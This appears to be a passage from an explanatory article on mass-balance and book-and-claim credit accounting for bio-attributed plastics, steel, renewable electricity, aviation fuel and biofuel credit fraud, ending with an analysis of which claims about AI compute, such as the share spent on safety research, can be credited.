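The credit on an output also can't exceed the share of the output that could have come from the eligible input. All of a tonne of ethylene can come from naphtha, so ethylene can carry credit for its full weight. At a PET plant whose only credited input is glycol, the limit would be about 31%, the glycol's share of the polymer's weight. The Decision doesn't cover PVC, but under the same test INOVYN's "100% Bio-attributed PVC" could carry credit from naphtha for at most about 43% of its weight, the share that is carbon and hydrogen.

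The third condition bars reallocation where both the inputs and the outputs are polymers. Suppose a film maker melts 50 tonnes of polyethylene with a 20% recycled credit together with 50 tonnes that have none. The proportions of the mixture are known, so all 100 tonnes of film carry a 10% credit. The film maker can't declare 10 tonnes fully recycled and the rest ordinary. Some respondents to the UK consultation wanted packaging converters to be allowed to do this, to avoid complexity. The Commission's reasoning seems sounder. It justifies mass balance on the grounds that nobody knows where the eligible material went, which doesn't apply when the proportions are recorded, as they would be for a logged computing job.

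Article 7 allows the operator to move credit "among the different outputs", so the cracker's ethylene could take all 70 tonnes. It doesn't spell out whether the operator may then assign all of that credit to 70 of the 300 tonnes and none to the other 230. Anyone borrowing the rule for another purpose should settle this explicitly, because it determines whether a customer sees a claim of 23% or 100%.

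The rules may also change. The Commission plans to review its allocation method as recycling technology develops, and the UK government has promised to keep its own choice under review.

### The case for letting the operator choose

The commercial argument is that a company with a small amount of expensive feedstock needs a product that somebody will pay extra for. Straub and colleagues explain it with a fictitious steelmaker that builds one cleaner plant beside its old ones. In a version with illustrative numbers, the new plant makes 100 tonnes of steel at 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, and the old plants make 900 tonnes at 2.0, so the average is 1.88. Few buyers will pay much more for steel that is 6% cleaner. Free attribution lets the company sell 100 tonnes with a claimed footprint of 0.8 and use the premium to pay for the new plant or to replace another old one.

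Krueger, Krkljuš and Reuber (2026), in *Chemical recycling*, tried to measure the effect for a petrochemical plant. All three work for BASF, which sells mass-balanced products. Their Cost Multiplier Index expresses the cost to the buyer as a multiple of the cost of purely fossil production. They assume, as an example, that recycled feedstock costs 2.5 times as much as fossil feedstock and that only one of the plant's products has a market. The index is then 2.5 under non-proportional attribution and 15 under proportional attribution.

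The difference arises because the proportional rule assigns most of the credit to products whose buyers won't pay for it, so the buyers of the one product who will pay have to cover the whole cost. Since 15 is six times 2.5, those buyers appear to be paying for six tonnes of recycled feedstock to get credit for one.

Krueger and colleagues call their cases illustrative and extreme, and the multiplier of 15 does look too high for a real plant, because the company could still sell the other products as ordinary chemicals. If five of the six tonnes earned back the price of fossil feedstock, the multiplier would be 10.

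The effect is smaller for the cracker. At the same price ratio, 100 tonnes of bio-naphtha costs 150 units more than fossil naphtha, where one unit is the price of a tonne of fossil naphtha. If only the ethylene customers will pay extra, the operator must recover 5.0 units per tonne of credit under the proportional rule. This falls to 3.3 under polymer-only, 2.1 under fuel-use excluded and 1.6 if fuel credit counts. The proportional rule more than doubles the premium compared with fuel-use excluded, which could easily prevent a sale, but the gap is well short of sixfold.

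The financial advantage of free attribution would disappear if the buyers of propylene and the other chemicals also paid for their share of the credits. All 70 tonnes of credit would then earn 2.1 units per tonne under the proportional rule too. The economic case for free attribution therefore depends on uneven demand, which is plausible today, when a few brands and makers of regulated products want credited plastic and most buyers don't. The case would weaken if recycled or bio-based content became a general requirement. Krueger and colleagues say that non-proportional attribution is the usual method in voluntary markets for materials, while some regulated markets require proportional attribution.

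Petrochemical companies similarly argued to the UK government that investors won't fund a chemical recycling plant, which needs a large upfront investment, unless a high share of its output can carry the credit. One respondent observed that crackers are so large that the recycled share of their total production can be tiny.

Another respondent argued, less convincingly, that limits on moving credit have no scientific basis because chemistry provides no proportional link between a given input and a given output. The two feeds may well break down slightly differently, so the true share in ethylene could be 9% or 11% rather than 10%, but that uncertainty is not evidence that the share is 100%. A different respondent proposed a better approach, in which operators would use the proportional figure unless they could show that their process distributes the material differently.

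### What the critics object to

Under free attribution, a percentage on a label can look like a measurement of the product's contents without being one. Asher (2026), in the Mongabay environmental news article *Plastic industry bookkeeping plans hide chemical recycling harms, critics say*, points to single-use items labelled "20% recycled plastic". Shoppers might reasonably take this to mean that a fifth of the item is recycled material, which may be untrue. NGOs and food packagers similarly told the UK government they thought free allocation would misrepresent recycled content and make it hard to advertise that content without breaching the Green Claims Code, the UK competition authority's guidance on environmental advertising.

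Asher presents the point about shoppers as an inference. A survey could test it by showing people the label and asking what they think the item contains. The inference is still fair for a label like this, because "20% recycled" reads as a plain statement about the contents, while a shopper may at least pause over an odd phrase such as "100% bio-attributed". In the cracker example, the 23% looks modest but is more than double the physical share.

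The critics also dislike where the extra credit comes from. Under the fuel-exempt method, recycled feed that physically went into waxes, tarmac or medicines can raise the claimed recycled content of packaging. The polymer-only method rules that out, but some UK respondents worried that a small amount of packaging could still take all the credit from other plastics. They said this would give a company no reason to increase the share of waste that becomes packaging. The problem grows as that share shrinks, and Asher cites estimates that only 0.1% to 6% of the waste fed into pyrolysis, the most common type of chemical recycling, becomes new plastic. Those estimates are for plastic waste and don't cover the yield from bio-naphtha.

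Mechanical recyclers, who shred and remelt plastic, also have a grievance, because their product has to contain the recycled material they claim, while chemical recyclers can move credit to whichever product sells for the highest price. Respondents warned the UK government that both the fuel-exempt and the polymer-only methods could give chemical recyclers an unfair advantage.

A further objection is that the claim no longer reflects how much fossil feed the operator has replaced. If the cracker's operator replaced only 1% of its feed, it would earn 7 tonnes of credit and could sell 7 tonnes of ethylene as 100% bio-attributed. An operator that replaced half of its feed would put the same "100%" on its product. The claims are equal in the sense that the buyer of either tonne has paid for a tonne's worth of credit. But the label doesn't show the public how far the company has moved away from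 fossil feed, and people could easily think it does. Publishing the plant's overall bio-based share next to the product claim would fix most of this problem at little cost.

Straub and colleagues describe a related problem in steel. Their interviewees said that producers were selling low-emission certificates based on a higher share of scrap. Steelmakers already recycle scrap routinely, so the certificates may reward business as usual. The interviewees also feared that companies would use these sales to put off expensive changes, such as making iron with hydrogen. The briefing suggests minimum requirements for the technology or the emission cut behind a claim. It says free attribution may be reasonable where a company has changed its technology, but notes that some experts warn against the practice altogether.

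### Stacked attribution

The briefing is harsher about what it calls *stacked attribution*, in which a company assigns the improvements from several inputs to one output, making that output appear better than any of the inputs was.

Suppose ordinary steel causes 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, and a mill changes part of its raw material so that every tonne causes 1.8. Ten tonnes of steel now save 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide in total. The mill assigns the whole saving to one tonne, sells it as zero-emission steel, and reports the other nine at the old figure of 2.0. Actual and reported emissions both total 18 tonnes, so the account balances, but the mill never made a tonne of steel with emissions below 1.8. Free attribution without stacking could not assign a figure lower than that, because it can assign only a performance that some real input achieved.

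Straub and colleagues give the example of Kobenable Steel. Its maker, the Japanese company Kobe Steel, claims that it "reduces 100% of CO2 emissions in steel production" on a mass balance basis. According to the briefing, the company still makes this steel by the traditional coal-based method, replacing only part of the raw material with direct reduced iron, and no available technology can make steel with zero emissions. The briefing adds that ISO's standards don't yet clearly separate stacking from other kinds of free attribution.

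Bio-content credits are hard to stack on one product, because a tonne of bio-naphtha is already entirely bio-based and no product can claim more than 100%. Greenhouse-gas savings are easier to abuse. A plant could combine the savings from bio-naphtha, renewable electricity and a more efficient furnace and assign them all to a few tonnes of plastic, and an auditor who checks only that the totals balance wouldn't notice. To prevent this, a rule can bar any output from claiming better performance than the best single input the plant used.

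### What a label may say

Trade customers receive a document that states whether the percentage comes from mass balance, but shoppers see only the label. The Commission's Decision covers the figures that EU countries report for drinks bottles and leaves the wording on the bottle to consumer law.

EU consumer law became stricter on 27 September 2026, when the rules in Directive (EU) 2024/825 began to apply. A company can no longer make general claims such as "green" or "eco-friendly" about a product unless it can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. It can't make a claim about a whole product that is true of only one part. It may display a sustainability label only if a public authority established the label or the label is based on a certification scheme with independent checks.

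"100% bio-attributed" is probably specific enough to avoid the ban on general claims. On PVC, however, the 100% refers only to the carbon feedstock, so a label that omits this limit could break the rule about whole products. The EU's older ban on misleading practices still applies, and it covers literally correct statements if their presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, including about what a product is made of.

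A German case suggests how a court might treat an unfamiliar accounting term. In June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice ruled against the sweet maker Katjes, which had advertised its production as "climate neutral". Readers could take this to mean that the company had cut its own emissions or that it had paid for offsets elsewhere. The court held that an advertiser must explain such an ambiguous term in the advertisement itself rather than refer readers to a website. The case did not involve mass balance, but "bio-attributed" is at least as easy to misread, and a QR code on the pack that links to an explanation may not be enough.

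The US Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides describe which environmental claims the agency is likely to consider deceptive, but they do not have the force of law. The 2012 edition bases a recycled-content percentage on the weight of recycled material in the finished product, but allows some averaging. In one example, a company that buys paper with varying recycled content from several suppliers may label its greeting cards "50% recycled" if that is the weighted average over the year, after losses. Asher reports that the agency also accepts rolling-average accounting for plastics, and that the industry is lobbying regulators to allow more opaque methods. By the reasoning in the greeting-card example, a claim of 10% for the cracker's output looks defensible, but claims of 23% or 100% far exceed the average for the inputs.

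British respondents agreed that labels need to be clear and transparent, and recognised that consumers find mass balance hard to understand. Some thought it might be important to distinguish mechanically recycled content from content assigned by mass balance. They also pointed out that certification schemes already offer logos and standard wording. The UK government's reply to this part of the consultation dealt with the tax and did not prescribe any wording for packs.

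A customer might make polyethylene bottles from the 70 tonnes of ethylene that the operator sells as fully credited. Here is how accurately some possible labels would describe those bottles.

| Wording | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|
| "Made from plants" or "100% bio-based" | No. About 10% of the carbon comes from plants if the operator fed the bio-naphtha in evenly, and possibly none if it didn't |
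| "100% bio-attributed" | Yes, according to the account, but few shoppers will know what it means |
| "We replaced fossil raw material with plant-based material in our supply chain to match this bottle. The bottle itself may contain none." | Yes, and a shopper can understand it |

The third version is long, and a marketing department won't like it, but it includes both facts a buyer needs: somebody used the plant-based material, and that material may be in another product.

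The operator's contracts also have to stop customers who buy uncredited plastic from making any bio-based claim about it. With even feeding, the 230 tonnes of uncredited ethylene contain about 23 tonnes of plant-based material, so a customer could have a sample tested and truthfully label its product "10% bio-based". Laboratory evidence would support that label, and the books would support labels based on the 70 tonnes of credit, but together the claims could reach 93 tonnes in an account that allows only 70.

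## Selling certificates separately from the product

Under mass balance, a credit must accompany a delivery of goods. Book and claim removes that condition, so the plant-based claim becomes a certificate that can be owned and priced separately from the product. The cracker's operator could sell its ethylene to a nearby film maker as an ordinary fossil product and sell the certificate to a cosmetics company on another continent.

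Electricity companies have traded such certificates for more than twenty years. *Managing Corporate Carbon Emissions with Book-and-Claim*, by the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, also lists US renewable fuel credits as an established example and describes newer systems for aviation fuel, fertiliser and cement.

### From issue to retirement

ISO calls the certificate a "transferrable instrument with entitlement to claim", or TIEC. Only the certificate's owner has the right to claim the property it represents. For example, if a wind farm generates 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity in March and belongs to a system that issues one certificate per MWh, it receives 1,000 certificates.

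The farm submits its meter readings, and once someone has verified them, the system issues 1,000 certificates. According to Beveridge & Diamond, a verified production event has to come first, so the farm can't get certificates for electricity it only expects to generate. A buyer should still ask who verified the readings, because ISO's definition of a verification body includes first parties, so the producer could verify its own. The environmental group Bellona says in its position paper *Book and Claim* that an independent third party should do the verification.

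The certificates go into a registry, a database run by what ISO calls a recordkeeper. The registry shows who owns each certificate and whether that owner can still sell it. A system may have several recordkeepers, provided nobody can trade certificates for the same electricity on two platforms at once. The system's rules must define the area where certificates are valid, which producers can earn them, and what kinds of consumption they can cover.

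The farm sells all its electricity to the local utility. It sells 600 certificates to a broker, who resells them to a software company, and the recordkeeper records the new owner at each sale. The farm can no longer call the matching 600 MWh renewable, although its turbines generated them.

Before the software company claims to have used 600 MWh of wind power, it has the recordkeeper retire the certificates, which permanently takes them off the market. Otherwise, the company could sell the certificates after making its claim, and the buyer would then make the same claim. ISO's rules also cover expiry, so that a system can stop companies from using old certificates to cover this year's consumption.

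A mass-balance credit works differently, as ISO's comparison of the two models shows.

| | Mass-balance credit | Book-and-claim certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Area it covers | A process, a site, several sites or a transport operation | A region, a network such as a power grid, or a market |
| Can another company buy it without the goods? | No | Yes |
| How it supports a claim | The company assigns it to part of its output | The owner retires it and makes a claim about its own consumption |

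ISO also considers book and claim unsuitable for tracing the safety of food or medicines. A certificate for a tested batch does not protect a patient who takes an untested one, even if the registry is perfect. The same problem arises with an AI training run that nobody reviewed.

### What remains after the sale

Once a producer has sold a certificate, everyone else has to treat the goods as uncertified, just like the cracker's uncredited ethylene.

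Suppose a grid carries 100 MWh, of which 30 comes from wind and 70 from coal plants that emit 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. Total emissions are 56 tonnes. One company buys certificates for 20 MWh of wind power and reports zero emissions for the 20 MWh it uses. The remaining 80 MWh, called the *residual mix*, consists of 10 from wind and 70 from coal, so it averages 0.70 tonnes per MWh. The grid's other customers should use this average to calculate their emissions. If they use the grid average of 0.56 instead, they report only 44.8 tonnes, and nobody reports the other 11.2.

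Many places have no published figure for the residual mix. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes a proposal that would make companies in those places use a fossil-fuel figure for any electricity they haven't matched with certificates or a standard utility supply. The other customers in the example would then report 64 tonnes, which is 8 too many, but this error wouldn't let anyone claim clean electricity they aren't entitled to.

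The residual is harder to apply outside electricity. Straub and colleagues give the example of a new low-emission steel plant that sells its certificates to a technology company abroad and its steel to a machinery manufacturer. The manufacturer knows that its steel was made with low emissions. If it reports a higher figure because the technology company bought the claim, its account of its physical supply chain is wrong, but if it reports the low figure, both companies may claim the same saving. Most manufacturers also use industry averages for materials like steel, so they have no supplier figure to adjust.

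Separate accounts would remove much of this conflict. GHG Protocol (2026) advises companies that want to start early to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of climate projects separately, without subtracting one from another. The machinery manufacturer could put the steel's actual emissions in its physical account and the residual figure in its market-based account. The technology company would show the certificates only in its market-based account. Straub and colleagues support separate accounts as long as the physical one stays primary, because companies will be tempted to advertise whichever figure looks best.

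Governments can double count too. If a cement plant in one country cuts its emissions and a company in another buys the certificates, the first country's inventory still counts the cut. Bellona points out that national inventories may draw on corporate data, so a certificate that a company has mixed into its physical figures could reduce the second country's reported total as well.

### Does buying a certificate change anything?

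Even when a registry prevents all double counting, buying a certificate may not cause more of the certified activity than would have happened anyway. Whether it does is the question of *additionality*. If the wind farm was already profitable, the software company may have paid its owners a little extra without adding any wind power.

The best-known evidence is a 2022 study in *Nature Climate Change*, "Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets". Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues examined 115 companies with climate targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks corporate targets against the Paris Agreement. According to a Newswise press release on the study, *Companies’ use of renewable energy certificates masks inaction on carbon emissions*, the data came from company submissions to CDP, a large environmental disclosure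 database.

Between 2015 and 2019, the companies reported a 31% fall in emissions from the energy they bought. When the researchers recalculated the figure without the certificates they considered ineffective, the fall shrank to about 10%. Most of the real reduction came from power grids becoming cleaner, and the companies cancelled out some of it by using more electricity. Of the 115 companies, 89% had used certificates to claim reductions.

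The companies appeared to be on course only by the reported figures. SBTi required annual cuts of at least 4.2% of the starting level to match a 1.5°C limit on warming. The reported fall works out at nearly 8% a year, but the recalculated fall is about 2.5%. Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reports the researchers' estimate that 42% of the cuts the companies had pledged in this category would not be real.

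These numbers show how much of the reported progress depended on certificates, but they aren't independent evidence that certificates fail to get wind farms built. Bjørn and colleagues based that claim on earlier research, which found certificate prices too low and too uncertain to influence investors. They treated certificates from power purchase agreements differently. Under these agreements, a company commits to buying electricity and certificates from a particular generator for ten years or more, and the generator can use that guaranteed income to raise money for construction.

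Platts' *Interest in future vintages grows in US voluntary REC market* (2025) put Texas certificates for non-solar renewable electricity generated that year at $2.10 per MWh in August 2025, and a trader said the voluntary market had been oversupplied for years. At that price, a company that uses 100,000 MWh a year can call all of it renewable for $210,000. Few wind farms are likely to go ahead because of an extra $2 per MWh that might not be there next year.

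*Impacts of Voluntary Renewable Energy Demand on Deployment* (O'Shaughnessy, 2025), written for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reached a more favourable conclusion. *New EPA Report Highlights Voluntary Market Impact on Renewable Deployment*, from the Center for Resource Solutions, highlights the upper estimate, that voluntary buyers were responsible for up to 60% of the non-hydropower renewables built beyond state mandates from 2014 to 2023. The center certifies renewable energy certificates, so it has an interest in the result.

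Brander (2025), a co-author of the 2022 study, responds that the report's lower estimate attributes only 7% of new renewable capacity to certificate revenue. The analysis takes its figure for how strongly supply responds to price from a 2011 working paper about certificates that power companies had to buy by law. Investors can count on that demand more than on voluntary purchases. Brander adds that long grid-connection queues have probably weakened the response since then.

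The 7% and the 60% have different denominators, so they don't form a range. The report covers power purchase agreements as well as ordinary certificates. Even if the higher figure is right, it is weak evidence about a company that buys last year's cheapest certificates in December.

### Matching electricity by the hour

A company can also buy enough certificates for the year while using electricity at times when its chosen wind and solar farms generate nothing. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a paper on AI's demand for power, expresses this gap mathematically. Let ℓ be the electricity a company uses in an hour and m the clean electricity delivered for it. The shortfall is ℓ − m in hours when this is positive, and zero otherwise. The average shortfall, which the paper calls the "timing wedge", is

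W = E[(ℓ − m)⁺]

where E means the average and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Annual matching requires only that the averages of m and ℓ be equal. In that case the average shortfall equals the average surplus, E[(m − ℓ)⁺]. The company's total looks perfect because the surplus in some hours cancels the shortfall in others, but the grid still has to cover every shortfall when it occurs.

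A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock might buy certificates from a solar farm that delivers 200 megawatts for twelve hours a day and nothing for the other twelve. Both totals are 2,400 MWh a day, so the data centre can call itself 100% renewable. But half of its electricity, an average of 50 megawatts over the day, comes from other sources.

*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026), a review of the sector's energy claims, finds that annual matching remains the usual method. Google has matched its annual use with renewable purchases since 2017, but it reported an hourly carbon-free energy score of only 66% in 2024. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes Google's expanding use of certificates that record the hour of generation.

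Researchers have studied the effects of selling certificates separately most closely for hydrogen, because making it from water takes so much electricity. *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025) summarises several modelling studies. In a study by Ricks and colleagues, hydrogen plants that matched their electricity use to renewable generation annually caused more emissions per unit of hydrogen than the ordinary process, which uses natural gas. Matching hourly brought emissions close to zero where competition for renewable energy was fairly low. In a study by Giovanniello and colleagues, the result for annual matching depended heavily on how the modellers interpreted additionality, the requirement that the renewable supply be new, while hourly matching consistently did better than natural gas. Annual matching can fail to reduce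 emissions because a plant buys certificates from wind and solar farms that developers would have built anyway.

The GHG Protocol is revising its Scope 2 rules, which cover emissions from purchased energy. Since 2015 companies have had to report two figures. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the market-based figure reflects the company's contracts and certificates. The current rules ask companies to match certificates "as close as possible" to the time of consumption. The proposed revision would require large organisations to match certificates to consumption in every hour, and to use certificates only from places that could plausibly deliver electricity to them. The second requirement would stop a company on a coal-heavy grid from relying on certificates from old Norwegian hydropower plants, a practice that Bjørn and colleagues describe.

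Nearly 1,100 responses arrived from 56 countries by the end of January 2026, and both requirements received low support as proposed. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, so the result partly reflects the views of organisations that would have to do the extra work. Opponents said that stricter rules would drive buyers out of the voluntary market. Supporters replied that only demand tied to a time and place helps finance clean power where it's needed. GHG Protocol's chief executive, Tim Mohin, told the sustainability news site Trellis that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard", a more positive reading than the official summary's.

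In July 2026 GHG Protocol's standards board considered keeping both approaches as separate measures that support different claims. The meeting summary, *Independent Standard Board* (2026), records a supermajority in favour in an informal poll, but no formal decision. GHG Protocol is developing the standard jointly with ISO. The next consultation should be in the second quarter of 2027, and the final standard should appear in late 2028.

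SBTi has moved sooner. In *Addressing the challenges of scope 2 emissions reporting* (2022), its reply to the *Nature Climate Change* study, it shared the concern about companies using "low-impact instruments". According to Trellis, SBTi's new corporate standard leaves hourly matching optional for now, but Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that major energy users will have to disclose how closely they match. That seems a sensible first step, because a company can keep its annual claim of 100% while readers also see the 66%.

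### Scarce fuel and distant buyers

Certificates have a better justification in aviation. Sustainable aviation fuel, which refiners make mostly from biomass, is expensive and available at few airports. Suppose a refinery supplies it to an airport in the Netherlands, and a consulting firm in Nairobi wants to pay for cleaner flights. Shipping a few tonnes to Kenya would add cost and emissions for no climate benefit. With book and claim, an airline in the Netherlands burns the fuel, and the Nairobi firm pays the extra cost and receives the certificate.

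The contracts have to say exactly what the firm has bought. Under normal carbon accounting, a flight's emissions correctly appear in both the airline's own account and the supply-chain account of the passenger's employer. But a second employer must not claim the same fuel, and the airline must not sell the saving again to its passengers in the Netherlands. Beveridge & Diamond advise parties to define each environmental right they transfer and to work out how the sale interacts with tax credits and fuel mandates.

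Mandates can also undermine additionality. Since 2025, EU law has required fuel suppliers to include at least 2% sustainable fuel in what they supply to EU airports. If a supplier sells certificates for that first 2%, the buyer helps pay for something the supplier had to do anyway. A certificate for fuel beyond the mandate has a much stronger claim to additionality.

Straub and colleagues think separate tests of additionality may be unnecessary for a technology that is truly new or hard to obtain, because almost any demand helps it grow. They would apply this exception strictly, and only to technologies that fit a path to net-zero emissions. For mature technologies like wind power, they want further evidence, such as a long-term contract that helped to finance a new plant. Bio-based aviation fuel meets the test of scarcity, but the biomass is scarce too, and chemical companies also want it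 for products such as bio-attributed plastic. A certificate that increases the supply of this fuel might do so partly by diverting feedstock from a cracker.

GHG Protocol rules don't currently let companies use certificates sold separately from the product to reduce the direct and supply-chain emissions they report in their main inventories, though some companies already claim these reductions.

Bellona generally opposes trading emission-reduction certificates. It accepts that they can help a cement producer that has invested in cleaner equipment, because cement is too heavy and cheap to ship to distant buyers who would pay extra. But it fears that producers will make small improvements, assign them to exports for countries with strict rules, and leave local production mostly unchanged, so people near the plant would still live with the dust and pollution. Bellona prefers measures such as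 public purchasing rules. It cites Zurich, where a requirement to use less energy-intensive cement in public projects changed the local industry without certificates.

If governments allow the trade anyway, Bellona wants each certificate tied to a specific project that makes deep cuts, and it would ban pooling small savings across sites. Only first-of-a-kind projects would qualify, sales would stay within the European Economic Area, and the system would have an agreed end point. Claims could not exceed what current technology can achieve, which would also rule out the stacked claims some steelmakers advertise.

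Straub and colleagues argue that book and claim serves a different purpose from mass balance and isn't just a weaker form of it. They see it as suited to cases where nobody can trace the goods, as on a power grid, or where buyers can't yet obtain a new technology. Their conditions are close to Bellona's, since they too would start with a few uses where the benefit is likely to be greatest. In practice, they and Bellona disagree mainly about geography. Bellona's limit would make oversight easier, but it would exclude the firm in Nairobi, whose distance from the fuel is the best reason for having a certificate.

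### When the first entry is false

A registry can track every sale correctly and still contain certificates for goods that never existed. In the United States, biofuel producers generate credits for the fuel they make, and oil refiners buy them to meet a legal quota. Rodney Hailey, who ran the Maryland company Clean Green Fuel, sold more than 30 million of these credits for about $9 million without producing any biodiesel. Buyers saw that the credits came from a company registered with the EPA, but nobody had checked that it had made any fuel. In 2013 a federal court sentenced Hailey to more than twelve years in prison, and the EPA made refiners replace the invalid credits they had used.

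The EPA then set up a voluntary programme in which independent auditors verify credits. The programme failed to stop a scheme involving Gen-X Energy Group, a company in Washington State. US prosecutors said the participants generated at least 60 million credits for fuel that either never existed or had already been through the process once. A visitor to the plant could have seen biodiesel coming out without realising that biodiesel was also going in. An auditor who compared the credits with independently confirmed deliveries of raw oil would have had a better chance of detecting the scheme. Genscape, one of the programme's auditors, had verified some of the credits, and the EPA later ordered it to replace invalid ones. Two organisers received prison sentences of just over ten and eleven years.

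In Europe, the main worry is false labelling of the raw material. Fuel from waste, such as used cooking oil, can count more towards national targets than fuel from crops, so a trader can profit by passing off fresh palm oil as waste. After European producers complained about a surge of cheap biofuel from China in 2023, ISCC carried out extra audits and suspended some companies' certificates. The ordinary audits had relied heavily on declarations from earlier suppliers, and radiocarbon testing can't tell used oil from fresh. A suspension alone doesn't prove fraud, because a company can also lose its certificate for poor records or refusing an inspection.

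The EU's Union Database should make some of this cheating harder. EU law requires companies to record consignments of renewable fuel, their sustainability details and each transfer, from the raw material's origin to the point where the fuel reaches the market. If a trader buys 100 tonnes of used cooking oil and tries to sell 150, or sells the same 100 tonnes twice, the entries won't match. The EPA's electronic system for credit trades, which has run since 2010, also makes it difficult to sell one credit to two buyers.

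Gen-X's false credits passed through the EPA's system because each had its own valid number. The Union Database has the same weakness at the start of the supply chain. If a collector enters palm oil as used cooking oil, the totals will still balance. To detect the false entry, an inspector has to visit the restaurants that supposedly supplied the oil, or work out whether they could have produced that much.

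## Deciding which claims about AI compute can be credited

Even if inspectors visited every restaurant that supplied used cooking oil and found every database entry correct, the value of the credits would still depend on the property they certify.

A credit for plant-based carbon can move from one tonne of plastic to another without misleading anyone who understands the label. Only some properties of AI compute can be credited this way. There appears to be no published standard for deciding which, so the test below is new analysis and has not been tried on any real scheme. It starts from four features that make mass-balance accounting work for plastics.

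### Four conditions

Crediting a property to an output of the company's choice is sound only if all four conditions hold:

- The property attaches to a quantity that the process conserves. A cracker can't create carbon, so no more plant-based carbon can leave it than went in.
- Certified and uncertified units are interchangeable. Ethylene from bio-naphtha and ethylene from fossil naphtha work equally well in a bottle.
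- The benefit depends on the total, whichever unit carries the credit. Ten tonnes of bio-naphtha replace the same amount of fossil naphtha whoever buys the credited plastic.
- A known conversion factor links input to output. The cracker's operator can work out that 100 tonnes of bio-naphtha supports 70 tonnes of credit, and an auditor can repeat the sum.

A quick check is whether physically swapping two units would affect anyone. If two customers had received each other's ethylene, neither would be better or worse off, so a swap on paper does no harm. If a physical swap would matter, a swap on paper hides an important difference between the units.

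The table applies the conditions to bio-naphtha and to five properties that somebody might want to certify in AI.

| Property | Conserved quantity? | Interchangeable units? | Does only the total matter? | Known conversion factor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-based feedstock | Yes, carbon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low-carbon electricity | Yes, megawatt-hours | Yes | Yes, apart from time and place | Yes |
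| Share of compute spent on safety research | Yes, chip-hours | After adjusting for the type of chip | Mostly | No, if the claim is about safety |
| Work done in a secure data centre | Chip-hours yes, security no | Same arithmetic, different exposure to theft | Not for a claim about one model | Only for chip-hours |
| A run that passed safety review | No | No | No | No |
| A model that is safe | No | No | No | No |

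The wording of a claim can affect whether it should be credited. The same records may support the claim that "a third of this company's computing took place in audited buildings" but not the claim that "this model comes from an audited building."

### Low-carbon electricity

Claims about electricity use are the easiest to credit, because a data centre's meter records a total that the operator can divide among jobs so that the shares add up to the reading. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the run uses about 69,000 megawatt-hours. The speed and power draw are round figures for illustration, but a real operator could measure them.

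If the company buys wind power for one such run and credits it to another of the same size, emissions stay the same. Doubts remain about whether the wind power is generated in the same hours that the run uses electricity, and whether the purchase adds any wind power, but these apply to every buyer of renewable energy certificates. The claim also doesn't describe what the model can do, so a label that just said "certified compute" would be easy for customers to misunderstand.

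### The share of compute spent on safety research

Safety research includes testing whether models behave as intended and finding ways to keep them under control. Chip-hours used for it can be added up without double counting, because an hour used for safety experiments can't also be used for training. The benefit may also depend mainly on the total, since a technique developed on one model can protect others.

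Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model in which compute used for safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the risk from later systems. A lab divides its growing compute among safety research, customers and capability research, which makes models more powerful. If going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts that chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

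Those percentages follow from the model's assumptions. Nobody has measured how much safety an extra chip-hour adds, so there is no conversion factor for a claim about safety itself. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI companies promise a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach a certain capability score. It takes that figure from nuclear power, where plants often spend 20 to 30% of capital costs on safety, and uses the midpoint. The figure may be a reasonable opening bid in a negotiation, but nobody can work out from the price of a reactor's safety systems how many chip-hours it takes to make a model controllable.

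A claim about volume alone ("we used this many chip-hours for safety research") doesn't require the missing factor, but someone still has to decide what counts. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully can make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their compute. They would count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give. Their strict rule seems right for this purpose, because a company under pressure to show a high safety share would otherwise have a strong incentive to relabel its ordinary research as safety work.

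The choice of denominator, total compute or research compute, matters as much. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers that check for misuse, with most of the rest serving customers. If all the other research is safety work, safety accounts for 4% of total compute or about 6% of research compute. If the classifiers count as both safety and research, safety's share of research compute is 11%.

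In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published a snapshot of its own compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers only that week and leaves out the compute that serves customers. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify such numbers, which would make the claim much stronger.

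### OpenAI's 20% pledge

There was never an account for tracking the best-known promise about safety compute. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" on this work over four years.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people who knew the work of the team that was promised the compute. One said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. All said the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing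 it, and didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

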